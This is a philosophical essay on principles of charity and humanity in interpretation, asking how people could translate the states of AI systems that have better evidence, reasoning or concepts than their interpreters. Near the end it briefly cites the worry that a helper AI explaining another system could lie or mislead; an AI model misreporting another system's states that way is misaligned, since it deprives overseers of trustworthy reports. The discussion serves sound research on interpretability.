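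Grandy thought we translate other people mainly to predict what they will do. As Siantonas sets out the argument, the interpreter translates what someone says, infers what that person believes and wants, and works out how the person will act. For the last step she needs a model of how beliefs and desires lead to action. Grandy considered decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, but objected that nobody predicts people that way in practice. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, suggests that Grandy's worry was about the calculation, which would need all of a person's beliefs and desires. People instead use themselves as the model, imagining that they have the few beliefs and desires that seem relevant and asking what they would do.

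This works only if the other person's beliefs and desires are connected in a familiar way. Siantonas imagines a man whose remarks can be translated in two ways. On one translation, he wants to dance with his bride and believes he will look clumsy. Most people would guess that he will dance anyway, since a bridegroom is expected to. On the other, he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. Nobody could say what he will do next, or whether he supports Leeds. Grandy called a translation useless if it connects beliefs and desires in a way "too bizarre for us to make sense of", so he wanted the "imputed pattern of relations among beliefs, desires, and the world" to resemble our own as closely as possible.

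The philosopher Daniel Dennett put the principle slightly differently. Lander University's *The Principle of Charity* quotes his recommendation to attribute to people the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". The two versions seldom lead to different interpretations of another person, because someone who thinks much as the interpreter does will usually believe what she would in the same place. But the choice of version matters if a system shares the general pattern and still reaches conclusions she never would, as it could.

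### The man with a martini

Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man isn't a philosopher, but there is a philosopher drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Paul is surely talking about the man in front of him and is wrong about the man's occupation, but an interpreter who wanted to make as many of Paul's sentences true as possible would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. In Gibson's version of the story, Paul thinks the man is a philosopher because he misheard the word "philatelist".

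Grandy concluded that it is better to attribute "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth". In Paul's place, we might easily be wrong about a man we were looking at, but we would have no opinion about a stranger in the garden. Grandy explained this difference by arguing that a person can have a belief about a physical object only if they have had some causal contact with it, however indirect. According to Siantonas, Grandy used this condition to derive a causal condition on knowledge, since knowledge requires belief, and used his view of translation to derive a causal theory of reference.

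The martini case is a stronger objection to maximizing truth than to Davidson, who also allowed for explicable errors. Gibson finds Davidson's later statements of charity very close to Grandy's principle and thinks the remaining difference is in how each would explain a mistake. Davidson relied on principles about how evidence ought to support belief, while Grandy's principle can also draw on how people actually think, including their bad habits.

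An interpreter can apply the causal condition to Paul because she knows what he can see. Suppose the speaker is instead a household robot that receives pictures from a camera in the garden. It may well be talking about the philosopher outside. If the interpreter knows about the camera, she will consider both men and perhaps ask the robot which one it means. If she doesn't, she will think the robot can't know about the man in the garden, and will explain its remark as a mistake about the man indoors. The true belief is mysterious to her only because she doesn't know how the robot acquired it. A better-informed system has many such beliefs, so an interpreter who prefers explicable falsehoods to mysterious truths will sometimes reject the correct translation.

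### When the system has more evidence

The robot with the camera has an advantage over the interpreter only in evidence, and Grandy's principle can deal with that once she knows about it. One of his objections to Quine was that what is obvious to a speaker depends on the speaker's situation, including past history, attention and "instrumentation". A poison hidden from the interpreter may be obvious to a system with a chemical sensor.

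Lewis gave a more exact version of the idea, though he called it an improved principle of charity. Let *M* be a method for forming beliefs from a lifetime of evidence, and let *V* be a set of basic values that, given certain beliefs, produces certain desires. An interpretation of Karl, the man in Lewis's example, is acceptable if some single *M* and some single *V* give approximately these results:

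*M*(our evidence) = our beliefs, and *M*(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs;

*V*(our beliefs) = our desires, and *V*(Karl's beliefs) = Karl's desires.

Lewis introduced this to allow for errors that Karl's evidence had led him into. But the equations work just as well if Karl has more evidence than we do.

If the interpreter learns what the extra evidence is, she can ask what she would believe if she had it. She will usually change her own mind at the same time, and the disagreement will disappear. More often, she knows only what kind of evidence the system has. She is then like a patient with a painful wrist whose radiologist has looked at the X-ray. He doesn't know whether the wrist is broken, but he expects the radiologist to know. Suppose the radiologist speaks a foreign language and says a word that means either "broken" or "sprained". If the patient maximized agreement, he would choose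 "sprained" because he already thinks the wrist is sprained. Grandy's principle of humanity improves on charity here. If the patient follows it, he recognizes that the X-ray makes the radiologist's opinion independent of his, and he waits to see whether she reaches for the plaster.

The interpreter still has to know what position the system is in. Hans-Johann Glock, whose objection Gibson discusses, asks how she could establish this before she understands any of the speaker's beliefs and desires. Gibson replies that the interpreter doesn't have to establish it first. She needs to know the speaker's physical situation, and can then compare whole interpretations to see which one fits that situation in a familiar way. A machine's physical situation can be easy to establish, because engineers know which sensors it has and can record everything that reaches them.

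An interpreter can have all of a system's evidence and still be unable to use it. A forecasting network, for example, may have learned from decades of measurements at thousands of weather stations. An interpreter who asked what she would believe after reading them all would have to admit that she would have forgotten most of them and found no pattern in the rest.

### When the system reasons better

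The difficulty is the same when the evidence can be stated in a few sentences. For example, a system might screen people for a disease that one person in a thousand has. The test detects every case, but it is also positive for 5% of healthy people. The system prints 0.02 beside each positive result. Among 100,000 people, the test is positive for all 100 who have the disease and for 4,995 of the 99,900 who don't. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is therefore 100/5,095, or about 0.02. A common answer is 0.95, which doesn't account for how rare the disease is.

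Suppose that the interpreter would put the chance that the patient is ill at 0.95. She knows all the same facts as the system, so when she asks what she would conclude in its place, her answer is again 0.95. If the printed number is the chance that the patient is ill, then by her estimate the system has made an enormous mistake. If it is the chance that the patient is healthy, it is close to her own figure of 0.05. Imagining herself in the system's place therefore gives her a reason to adopt the opposite of the correct translation.

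She can't avoid this by imagining she is cleverer. If she could follow the system's reasoning, she could reach its conclusion herself, and there would be no gap to allow for. If she can't, she uses her own reasoning in the imagined position and gets her own answer. The exceptions are cases where she hasn't thought hard enough. While trying to explain the strange 0.02, for example, she may count the healthy people who test positive and discover her mistake. She can also recognize some conclusions she would never have reached. Few people can see at a glance that 8,633 isn't prime, but anyone can confirm it by multiplying 89 by 97. To check an argument this way, though, she has to understand the sentences that state it, so she already needs part of the translation.

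Grandy's principle might even seem to support the interpreter's mistake. Gibson adopts Edward Stein's reading, on which the pattern we look for in others can include incorrect ways of reasoning. If people commonly ignore how rare a disease is, translating the system as ignoring it too makes the system more like us. This is good advice for interpreting another person, who may well have made the same mistake, but a system that can calculate the probability correctly has no such habit. Davidson's standard, how evidence ought to support belief, would exclude the fallacy in principle, but it would not help this interpreter because she is wrong about what the evidence supports.

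Lewis's equations still hold when the system is better informed than the interpreter, but Grandy's argument doesn't. Lewis required only that the two share a method, because he was asking how the physical facts settle what Karl believes. The method could be ordinary probability theory, which the interpreter follows roughly and the system follows closely. Grandy's interpreter has to use the method to make predictions, and she can't do that if she is unable to apply it.

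She can still work out what the system would do if it had a certain belief. Suppose it books everyone with a positive result for a routine second test and starts no treatment. She would do the same if she thought a patient had a 2% chance of being ill, but she would probably start treatment if she were 98% sure the patient was ill. So she has a good reason to read 0.02 as the chance of illness, although she has no idea how the system arrived at it. As long as she knows what the system wants, she can put herself in its place to work out how it would act on a belief, even though she can't work out the belief from the evidence this way.

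### When the system is made differently

With people, the interpreter can usually take the basic desires for granted. Lewis noted that training can change a person's values and way of learning. It might teach Karl to distrust hasty conclusions or to enjoy raw eel. Lewis thought we should build the effects of training into the principle if we know them from common sense, and otherwise ignore them and apply the principle less strictly. That seems enough for differences like a taste for raw eel. But a neural network has no body or childhood like ours, and a principle loose enough to cover every way it might differ from us would rule out very few translations.

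In the online discussion *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, one participant thinks it plausible that aliens would model the world somewhat as we do, since they live in the same universe, but does not assume that their motives would resemble ours. Another replies that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations we put on agents, so nobody could work out an agent's goals from all the physical facts without adding an interpretation. Davidson and Lewis would have said that beliefs need interpreting too. Still, desires are the weaker part of the analogy. A network that forecasts storms well must have states that track the weather, but forecasting well does not require its desires to resemble ours.

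Grandy's reason for using the analogy is also weaker here. We predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place because we usually have no better method. Researchers with a neural network can run a copy and see what it does in any situation they can reproduce. The copy will usually predict the network far better than imagining themselves in its place would, and they don't need a translation to use it. They want a translation to find out what the network knows about storms or diseases.

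For that purpose, a translation has to be correct, and a correct translation could be bizarre. Grandy objects that nobody could use the abacus translation to predict the man's behaviour. This doesn't show that the man has no such desire, and someone who watched him for a whole football season might learn to predict him quite well. Siantonas finds a similar distinction in the philosopher Colin McGinn, who thought interpreters have to presume that people generally trust their own experience. McGinn said that a person who systematically distrusted it would be impossible to interpret but could still exist.

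### Expecting good moves

A defender of Grandy can say that most of these difficulties come from Dennett's version of the principle. Grandy asked for a similar pattern of relations among beliefs, desires and the world, and two players can share that pattern without choosing the same moves. A weak chess player can't reliably predict a grandmaster's next move, since a player who could would be just as strong. But she can predict that she will lose. If the grandmaster leaves a queen where she can take it, she suspects a trap, because she treats a move that would be a blunder if she made it as a sign that she has missed something. The interpreter in the screening case should have treated the 0.02 the same way.

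This is the best reply available, and it shows that interpreters need not expect a system to share their conclusions. But the weak player's prediction assumes that the grandmaster wants to win, chooses moves in the belief that they will help, and is usually right about which moves help. She can get the first two assumptions by analogy with herself, but for the third she relies on the grandmaster's record. Even a beginner can tell how a chess game ended, so a record of wins is good evidence of true beliefs about chess. An interpreter who can't tell success from failure has no such record, and the shared pattern gives her no reason to expect that the system knows better than she does.

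The abstract pattern can also help her choose between some translations. Suppose a chess program prints K or L after every move, and the weak player guesses that one letter means "White is winning" and the other means "Black is winning". She can't judge the positions herself, but she notices that when the program plays White, it refuses draws after printing K and accepts them after printing L. Players who want to win refuse draws when they think they are winning, so K probably means "White is winning" and L "Black is winning".

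Her conclusion depends on the desire she attributes to the program. If it wanted to lose, it would refuse draws when it thought it was losing, and K would mean that Black is winning. She can reject this reading if the program learns from its results. It wins most of the games in which it refuses a draw as White, and a player who wanted to lose would soon notice that its moves were having the wrong effect. So she has to use all of Grandy's pattern, including how beliefs change in response to the world.

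It is less clear how much the pattern settles once the interpreter removes everything specifically human from it. Decision theory is the usual way to state what remains. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, its theorems let us derive degrees of belief and desire that represent those preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that an interpreter who relies on the existing theorems will be left with more than one interpretation, have a method that doesn't apply to ordinary agents, or need information that she can't have.

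They also mention an objection from the philosopher Robert Williams, who describes "bubble interpretations" on which an agent gives a very low probability to events beyond its immediate surroundings and doesn't care about them. A person's choices don't rule these out. An interpreter who follows Grandy can reject them because she cares about people in other towns and assumes that others do too. But a chess program may have no beliefs or desires about anything beyond the board, so a bubble interpretation of it could well be right. As the interpreter adds human detail to the pattern, fewer translations fit it, but she also has less reason to think that an unfamiliar system does.

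### Ten errors or none

The mushroom system keeps every kind labelled T out of food, and Grandy's principle favours translating T as "poisonous". The longer meaning, "poisonous or white-gilled", would require the system to dislike white gills, which neither the interpreter nor anyone she knows does.

She still has to decide what to make of the ten white-gilled kinds that she thinks are safe. If she knows that the system has analysed them with a chemical sensor, she can accept that it is better placed to judge and leave the question open. But suppose that it has only the descriptions in her own field guide and has drawn a better inference from them. She would conclude from those descriptions that the ten kinds are safe, so she will say that the system generalised too far from some poisonous relatives. She can explain that false belief, whereas a true belief that the mushrooms are poisonous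 would be mysterious to her. So although she translates T correctly, she still attributes ten errors to the system.

A mycologist who read the same field guide might conclude that all ten kinds are poisonous, and would find no errors. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson similarly argue that if three people with different beliefs, desires and evidence interpret the same person charitably, they will arrive at different interpretations. We could address this for mushrooms by letting the mycologist do the interpreting, but not for a subject where the system reasons better than every human expert.

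## Would it help to interpret for knowledge or rationality instead of agreement?

Charity and humanity fail in similar ways because an interpreter has to apply them using her own opinions and reasoning. But a principle of interpretation may either state what makes an interpretation correct or tell an interpreter how to look for the correct one, and her opinions matter only to the search. Similarly, a jeweller's acid test for gold sometimes gives the wrong result, but whether a metal is gold depends on whether its atoms have 79 protons.

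If charity states what makes an interpretation correct, it requires the system's beliefs to be mostly true in fact. A system that knows more than any human is then no counterexample, since it satisfies the principle better than we do. Physicians who bled their patients might have mistranslated such a system's word for "harmful", but their mistake would not have changed what the word meant. The problem arises when an interpreter tries to find the correct interpretation, because she has only her own opinion of what is true.

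Lewis used his all-knowing investigator to ask what makes an interpretation of Karl correct. It is awkward, then, that he measured Karl's beliefs against the interpreter's opinion, since that opinion can hardly help to settle what Karl believes. Siantonas leaves the interpreter's opinion out of his summary of Lewis's view, in keeping with Lewis's later work.

Davidson wanted to explain both interpretation and meaning. He began the 1973 paper by asking what we could know that would let us interpret Kurt, and how we could come to know it. In the introduction to a later collection, he asked what it is for words to mean what they do. Siantonas thinks most of Davidson's work is about interpretation, and the phrase "in our own opinion" makes sense in a rule for someone gathering evidence. Grandy mainly discussed how to translate, and left readers to decide how much this reveals about what makes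 a translation correct. But he also drew a theory of reference from his views on translation, so he must have thought it reveals a good deal.

Davidson also imagined an omniscient interpreter. He argued that if this interpreter must find a speaker mostly right, then the speaker is mostly right, because the interpreter's opinions are all true. When the interpreted system knows more than the interpreter, the positions are reversed, and the interpreter can't use the omniscient interpreter's method.

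A tie between two interpretations is more serious if the principle states what makes an interpretation correct than if it only guides the search for one, since a searcher can treat the tie as a reason to collect more evidence. *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams 2005) examines the view that words mean whatever the best theory of the language assigns to them. On this view, if two equally good theories assign London and Sydney to the word "London", there is no fact about which city the word refers to. The two readings of the mushroom label T tie in this way on truth, so even an account of what makes interpretations correct needs something besides truth.

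### Interpreting for knowledge

Timothy Williamson's *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004) proposed that reference by its nature maximizes knowledge. On this view, called knowledge maximization, the correct interpretation is the one on which the subject knows the most. McGlynn's *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (2012) discusses the example Williamson used to support the view in 2007.

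Emanuel wrongly believes that he can read people's life stories in their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms a long list of beliefs that he would express with "She is this" and "She is that". None of them is true of Celia, but by coincidence all are true of Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of. An interpreter who maximized true belief would say that "she" refers to Elsie, a mistake like the one in Grandy's martini case. On that reading, Emanuel knows none of these things, because he is only guessing, whereas if "she" refers to Celia, he at least knows that she is standing in front of him.

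Williamson suggests that a causal connection allows us to refer to a thing roughly when it also lets us gain knowledge of that thing. He accepts that the light reaching Emanuel's eyes from Celia's face matters to whether Emanuel is thinking about her. Explaining the thought by that connection alone would be simpler, but Williamson points out that many causes of a thought have nothing to do with its subject. Siantonas gives the example of a computer's login screen that shows a valley in the Alps. A glacier carved the valley and liquid crystals display it, yet the person at the keyboard thinks about the valley. Numbers are a different problem, since they don't seem to cause anything, yet we can still think about them.

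Knowledge here requires more than a true belief, since the subject must also be in no danger of being wrong. Someone who mistakes a screen for a window and sees rain on it may correctly believe that it is raining outside. But if the screen shows weather at random, they don't know that it is raining, because the screen could easily have shown sunshine.

Knowledge maximization doesn't turn every belief into knowledge. Siantonas imagines a man who says that all bloofs are verns, that all verns are miggles, and that some bloofs are not miggles. At least one of these claims is false whatever the three nouns mean, as long as each noun keeps the same meaning throughout.

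### A sensor and no camera

Suppose the mushroom system has no camera, only a chemical sensor that detects the poison, and that gill colour leaves no chemical trace. If T means "poisonous", the system knows whether T applies to each of the 100 kinds. If T means "poisonous or white-gilled", it knows that T applies to the forty poisonous kinds, because it knows they are poisonous. But it can't know that T fails to apply to the other sixty, because it can't tell that their gills aren't white.

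The interpreter can't do this count correctly, because she believes the ten white-gilled kinds are safe. If T means "poisonous", she thinks the system has false beliefs about those ten and knows the rest. If T has the longer meaning, she agrees with the system about all ten, but she has to regard the system as lucky, because it can't see their gills. So she would credit it with knowledge of only the thirty kinds she thinks are poisonous.

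| Meaning of T | Verdicts she agrees with | Verdicts she would count as knowledge | Verdicts that are knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Poisonous or white-gilled | 100 | 30 | 40 |

She chooses the wrong meaning if she counts agreements, but the right one by a wide margin if she counts knowledge, even though she is still mistaken about the ten kinds. The only new fact she needs is that the system has no camera, which an engineer who knows nothing about mushrooms could tell her.

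She can also find out whether the system is in a position to know that the ten kinds are poisonous. She can't say that it does know this while she thinks they are safe, because nobody can know a falsehood. But she could add measured amounts of the poison to mushrooms that she and the system agree are harmless, and see whether the sensor responds. If it responds every time, she has to suppose either that a good sensor fails on ten kinds that happen to have white gills, or that she is wrong about them.

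This works because the system has a source of information that she lacks. If it has only her field guide and has drawn a better inference from it, counting the verdicts it knows doesn't help her. The guide describes the gills, so the system could know that a kind is white-gilled. She would then credit it with knowing 100 verdicts on the longer meaning and 90 on the shorter, the same numbers she gets by counting agreements. Like the principle of humanity, knowledge maximization helps much more with a system that has better evidence than with one that reasons better.

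### Reference without knowledge

McGlynn argues that causal connections can settle what a thought is about even where there is no knowledge to maximize. In one variation, Emanuel sees Celia in a mirror without realising it. Besides his guesses about her life, he forms only the belief that she is standing in front of him, which is false because he is looking at a reflection. None of these thoughts would count as knowledge whether "she" referred to Celia or Elsie, yet he still seems to be thinking about Celia.

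McGlynn's main example is Jane, who is taking part in a trial of a hallucinogenic drug. She seems to see several people in her cubicle, but only one of them, Helen, is real. Jane happens to keep her attention on Helen and thinks, correctly, "She is freckled." Jane doesn't know that Helen is freckled, because she could just as easily have been looking at a hallucination. McGlynn still thinks her belief is about Helen.

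Williamson had already answered a related objection from the philosopher M. G. F. Martin. Someone looking at two identical pink sweets can think "That is pink" about the one on the left, although she is equally well placed to know that the one on the right is pink. Williamson replied that her thought opens a kind of mental file on the left-hand sweet. The file's connection to that sweet would let her gain knowledge of it in similar situations, which is why "that" refers to it. On this account, Jane would also be able to think about Helen, since she could learn about Helen through the same file if she were sober.

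McGlynn has no counterexample to this weaker principle, but thinks it makes the link between reference and knowledge too weak to be interesting. Siantonas disagrees. If the drug wore off, Jane would go on adding beliefs to the file she already had, whereas if Emanuel met Elsie, he would open a new one. So possible knowledge explains why Jane can think about Helen and Emanuel can't yet think about Elsie. But it is hard to say which possible situations count. Siantonas thinks that if the drug had cut Jane's brain off from her eyes completely, she would not be thinking about Helen at all. Williamson needs to explain why, in that case, the possibility of Jane being sober is too remote to count.

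The weaker principle is also less useful to an interpreter. Williamson wanted a reason to expect beliefs to be true, other people's as well as our own, and his original principle supplies one. If it is in the nature of beliefs to be knowledge, then a system's beliefs deserve some trust before anyone has checked them. McGlynn notes that the weaker principle gives no such assurance, because it requires only that a thinker could gain knowledge through the connection. An interpreter could use it to work out that T is about poison, but not as a reason to believe what the system has concluded about any particular mushroom.

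### Interpreting for rationality

In 2020, Robert Williams proposed that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person's behaviour makes the most sense given that person's experience. This view, rationality maximization, develops Lewis's idea that the person being interpreted believes and wants what he has good reason to. Siantonas illustrates it with someone who looks at the BBC Sport website. He may want the football scores and believe that the site reports them. Or he may want anteaters to belch and believe that visiting the site will make them do so. Either pair would lead him to the site, but his experience supports only the belief that it reports the scores.

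Williams therefore asks for more than consistency, which would not rule out his bubble interpretations. Lucy, who is in Leeds, signs the papers for a house in York. On one bubble interpretation, she believes that the house doesn't exist now but will be there when she arrives on Tuesday. Williams rejects this interpretation because Lucy ought not to believe this. He also has to say that she ought not to suspend judgement about whether the house exists. Otherwise, an interpretation on which she suspends judgement would survive.

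He assigns beliefs to particular internal states because an interpreter who studies only behaviour can't always tell whether a system has beliefs, which matters to anyone interpreting a machine. An imaginary agent called Blockhead behaves exactly as a normal thinker would, but it looks up every response in an enormous table. If someone asks the time, the table gives "It is 10am". Blockhead doesn't believe that it is ten o'clock, since nothing inside it plays the role of a belief.

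Rationality maximization deals easily with a disputed belief when the system had good evidence for it. The interpreter can say that the system was reasonable to believe that the ten kinds are poisonous, while she goes on believing that they are safe. This is fairer than calling the belief careless, but it also makes it easy for her to inquire no further. If she asks whether the system knows that they are poisonous, she can't answer yes without changing her mind.

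The harder case is again a system that reasons better than the interpreter does. Siantonas imagines Hardy, who has little mathematical ability and mutters "There are that many of them." If people believed everything their evidence supports, Hardy might mean that there are 21 prime numbers between 100 and 200, since this follows from arithmetical principles he accepts. Siantonas replies that a belief is rational in the relevant sense only if the believer holds it for good reasons, and Hardy would be guessing because he couldn't work out the number.

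That seems right about Hardy, but now suppose that he is the interpreter and a computer prints "21". The computer can work out the answer, so it is reasonable for it to believe that there are 21 such primes. Hardy doesn't know how many there are, so he can't use the reasonableness of the answer to identify what the computer means. The interpreter in the disease-screening case is worse off, because she has a definite and mistaken view of what the evidence supports. If rationality maximization is an account of what makes her interpretation correct, it favours reading 0.02 as the chance of illness. But Williams leaves the full theory of good reasoning for others to supply, so when she uses rationality maximization as a method, she will rely on her own theory, which leads her to 0.95.

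Even when her standards are good, she may have been misinformed. In another of Siantonas's cases, Suzy sees a red bean bag beside a blue one. John, who is usually honest, falsely tells her that trick lighting makes one bag look red and that the one that looks blue is really red. Suzy ignores him, and the next day she says "That one was red." An interpreter trying to make her as reasonable as possible might think she means the blue bag, since she had good reason to believe John. But she is surely talking about the red bag, and some philosophers would say she knows it was red, although it was unreasonable to ignore John.

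Siantonas answers that Suzy's belief comes from seeing the red bag. She ignored John on either interpretation, so the more reasonable one is that she believes what she saw. This is a good answer, and it makes the principle more useful to a less-informed interpreter. An interpreter who trusts John will think Suzy is wrong about the colour, but can still trace her belief to the bag. To apply rationality maximization here, the interpreter has to study the same kind of causal channels that Williamson emphasised.

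### Dispositions to know

Siantonas thinks that knowledge maximization gives too much weight to what people happen to know at the moment. Beatrice lives in Europe before Europeans have heard of Australia's black swans, and she believes that all swans are white. She knows this if her word "swan" covers only European swans, but she is wrong if it covers all swans, so Williamson's rule limits the word to European swans. When she later hears reports of black swans, she readily accepts that not all swans are white, and under the rule her word now has to cover both.

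It is more natural to say that the word kept its meaning and Beatrice changed her mind. An interpreter could try to get this result by choosing the interpretation that maximizes what she knows over her whole life. But then, if she had died before the reports arrived, her word would have had a different meaning all along, even though she had used it in exactly the same way. How she would respond to a black swan, however, stays the same.

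Siantonas therefore proposes that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person is best disposed to know. Someone who reads the departure boards at a station will generally learn more about the trains than someone who listens to the staff chatting, even if the boards are occasionally wrong. Other things being equal, an interpretation on which a passenger believes the boards is better, and a single error doesn't count against it. The proposal combines ideas from its two rivals, taking knowledge as the standard from Williamson and a concern with habits of thought as well as their results from Williams.

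The swans also show how a less-informed interpreter could use it. Suppose she has never left Europe, and a sailor tells her some swans are black. She could keep her opinion by deciding that he also uses "swan" for some other bird. To check, she could show him a white swan before and after dyeing it black, and then a goose. If he calls the dyed bird a swan and the goose a goose, colour isn't what makes a bird a swan in his language. She would probably sort the birds the same way, so she has reason to think that they mean the same thing by "swan" and disagree about the facts. She needs only local birds for this test. The painted mushroom tests the meaning of T in the same way.

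Her experiments show how the sailor would respond, but she still has to decide which of his responses are good ways of finding things out. Siantonas describes a traveller, Rogier, who coins the word "barnia" for the unusual barns of a foreign country. On his first day, he sees only fake barns from the road and calls them all barnias, but he stops when he looks behind the walls and discovers that they are façades. He was disposed both to apply the word and to withdraw it, and Siantonas takes the second disposition to show what the word meant from the start.

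We can follow this reasoning because we know that people learn more about a building by looking behind it. Suppose instead that a system applies a label to a thousand chemical compounds, runs a long calculation that no chemist understands, and then withdraws the label from sixty of them. It may have discovered that the label never applied to those sixty, or it may have made a mistake in the calculation. An interpreter who couldn't tell which had happened would not know whether to go by the system's disposition to apply the label to them or its disposition to withdraw it.

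## What if the system has concepts that the interpreter lacks?

An interpreter uses a rule of interpretation to choose among translations that she can state. She could state both readings of the mushroom label in her own words. But a better-informed system may sort things by a property that no human has thought of. The correct translation is then not among her options, so she cannot select it by using charity or any rival rule.

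Imagine people who have the concept of weight but not of mass. A system gives every object a number, M, which on the ground always matches the object's weight, so they translate M as "weight". Then they ask about a toolbox floating in a space station. As far as they can tell, it weighs nothing there, but the system gives it the same M as on the ground. They may decide that the system has made a mistake. Or they may translate M as "the weight a thing would have on the ground", which fits every number but doesn't explain why the system uses M to work out how hard a floating object is to push. They would do better to learn a new concept by comparing how hard it is to push the toolbox and an empty box.

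Davidson accepted that such gaps occur. He denied that a whole language could lie beyond translation.

### The argument against untranslatable languages

Davidson attacked the idea of a conceptual scheme, a way of organising experience that one culture or period might have and another might lack. To work out what a difference between schemes would be, he treated a scheme as a set of intertranslatable languages. English and German speakers, for example, can share a scheme because each language translates into the other. Two groups have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. The failure is complete if no significant range of sentences can be translated, and partial if some sentences can be and others can't.

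A quick argument against complete failure of interpretation is that any evidence that we couldn't interpret a creature's noises would equally be evidence that the noises weren't speech. Davidson accepted the conclusion, but thought the argument did little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language. He wanted to reach it instead by asking what else could make something a language.

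Defenders of conceptual schemes usually say that a language organises the world or experience, or that it fits them. Davidson argues that "organises" doesn't help, because only something with parts can be organised. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but wouldn't know how to organise the closet itself. So a language that organises experience must pick out things within it, and if those are events like losing a button or stubbing a toe, the language will be much like ours. Fitting doesn't help either, because a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory. An alien scheme would therefore be one that is "largely true but not translatable".

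The last step starts from Tarski's requirement that each T-sentence in a theory of truth translate the sentence it describes. Davidson took this requirement to be our best guide to the concept of truth, and concluded that we do not understand truth, as applied to language, independently of translation. If he is right, nobody can make sense of the idea of a language that is largely true but not translatable.

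This step is weaker than the others. Tarski's requirement is a test for theories that somebody has stated. If we can't translate a language, we can't state a theory of truth for it, so we can't say what it would take for any of its sentences to be true. It doesn't follow that none of them is true, or that nobody else could state the theory.

Davidson is more accepting of partial failures of translation. He allows that one language may have a predicate with no match in another, as long as both are about the same objects. Speakers can then see where translation fails. M is a case of this kind, since the system and the people are both talking about the toolbox.

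### Translation in one direction

Davidson distinguishes complete from partial failure of translation and adds in a parenthesis, "I shall neglect possible asymmetries." Neglecting them may matter little when both languages are human. But a better-informed system might be able to translate everything we say even though we can't translate everything it represents.

Suppose a grocer describes apples only as red or green and as large or small. She can distinguish four sorts of apple and, using "and", "or" and "not", pick out any combination of them, which gives her 2⁴ = 16 predicates. A system detects the same two features and two more that she can't perceive, so it distinguishes sixteen sorts and can express 2¹⁶ = 65,536 predicates. All of her predicates have exact translations in the system's vocabulary, but she can exactly translate only 16 of the system's.

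The grocer and the system have different schemes by Davidson's definition, because their languages aren't intertranslatable. But the difference isn't paradoxical, because the system makes all of her distinctions and some others, and she can understand that it makes these others without being able to make them herself.

One-way translation also avoids the quick argument. The system can talk to the grocer about apples in her language, so she has plenty of evidence that it has concepts. She has less reason to think that its answers are complete. If she asks it to describe, in her language, an apple it rejected, the description may be true but omit the feature that led the system to reject the apple.

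In most of Davidson's own examples, the interpreter has the concepts needed to describe what the other party thinks, which is the easier case. He remarks that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn is brilliant at describing how things were before a scientific revolution in the language we have used since. This shows that the later language can describe the earlier one. It doesn't show whether a physicist of the earlier period could have described the later theory without first learning it, which is the question facing an interpreter of a better-informed system.

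### Plutonian, Saturnian and English

Translating in stages may not close the gap, because translation isn't transitive. Saturnian might translate into English, and Plutonian into Saturnian, even though Plutonian doesn't translate into English. Small losses at each stage can add up. If each translation preserves 95% of what the previous one could express, and the losses are independent, ten translations preserve about 60% and thirty about 21%. A long enough chain would seem to lead to a language we couldn't translate at all.

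Davidson replies that the chain adds nothing new. We would have to know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. The Saturnian might tell us so, but then we would wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

This argument doesn't convincingly show that there could be no such chain, because the Saturnian could be translating Plutonian whether or not we could tell. It works much better as a point about evidence, and it applies directly to the proposal that people should rely on an AI they understand to explain one they don't. When the helper says "The other system believes that the bridge will fail", people need to know that the helper is right about the other system and that it means by "believes" what they mean. They can check the meaning of "believes" with ordinary examples, and they can partly check the helper's accuracy if it also predicts what the other system will do next.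 But these checks don't cover the reports that people can't understand or test, which are the ones they wanted the helper for.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk site, says that having a system explain its own unfamiliar concepts adds "an extra point of failure", because the system could lie or mislead. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers an AI that is not superintelligent but helps people with one that is. Conitzer expects the helper to understand the stronger system's perspective about as poorly as we do, though it might still be of some use.

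### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel attacked the view, which he attributed to Davidson, that whatever exists must be something that people like us could conceive of. He asked readers to consider people with a permanent mental age of nine. We can conceive of things that they never will, and there might be beings who can conceive of things that we never will. If someone with a mental age of nine argued that no truth could lie beyond their concepts, they would be wrong, and it is hard to see why the same argument should be any better when we give it.

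Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, traces the dispute to the premise that if a general concept of ours, such as existence, applies to a thing, then concepts within our reach can capture everything about it. Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds makes this premise look false, but Edward objects that it only explains why most people find it false. Davidson's reason for departing from common sense was his appeal to Tarski, which Nagel never discusses. Edward compares Nagel's reply to answering a determinist by explaining why it is natural to believe in free will.

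Nagel could have used the example of the nine-year-old more directly against the appeal to Tarski. A nine-year-old could make the same appeal, since a theory of truth stated in the nine-year-old's language has to translate other languages into that one. If the appeal worked, it would prove that nine-year-olds can express every truth.

Edward answers this on Davidson's behalf with an example. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game and learns that one player could have forced checkmate in four moves. The players explain how, using only words the child knows, but the child can't follow. In a later note, *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward adds that the child can follow a checkmate in two moves but finds the longer explanations too long. If the opponent has thirty possible replies at each turn, a checkmate in two requires considering 30 replies, and a checkmate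 in four requires considering up to 30³ = 27,000 sequences of replies. So a truth can be expressible in the child's language and still be beyond the child. Similarly, Davidson can hold that every truth is expressible in our language while admitting that we might never understand some of the sentences that express them.

This clears him of Nagel's charge, but it doesn't help an interpreter. An interpreter who had a correct English translation of a system's beliefs but couldn't understand it would be like someone who had memorised one of Quine's translation manuals without understanding either language.

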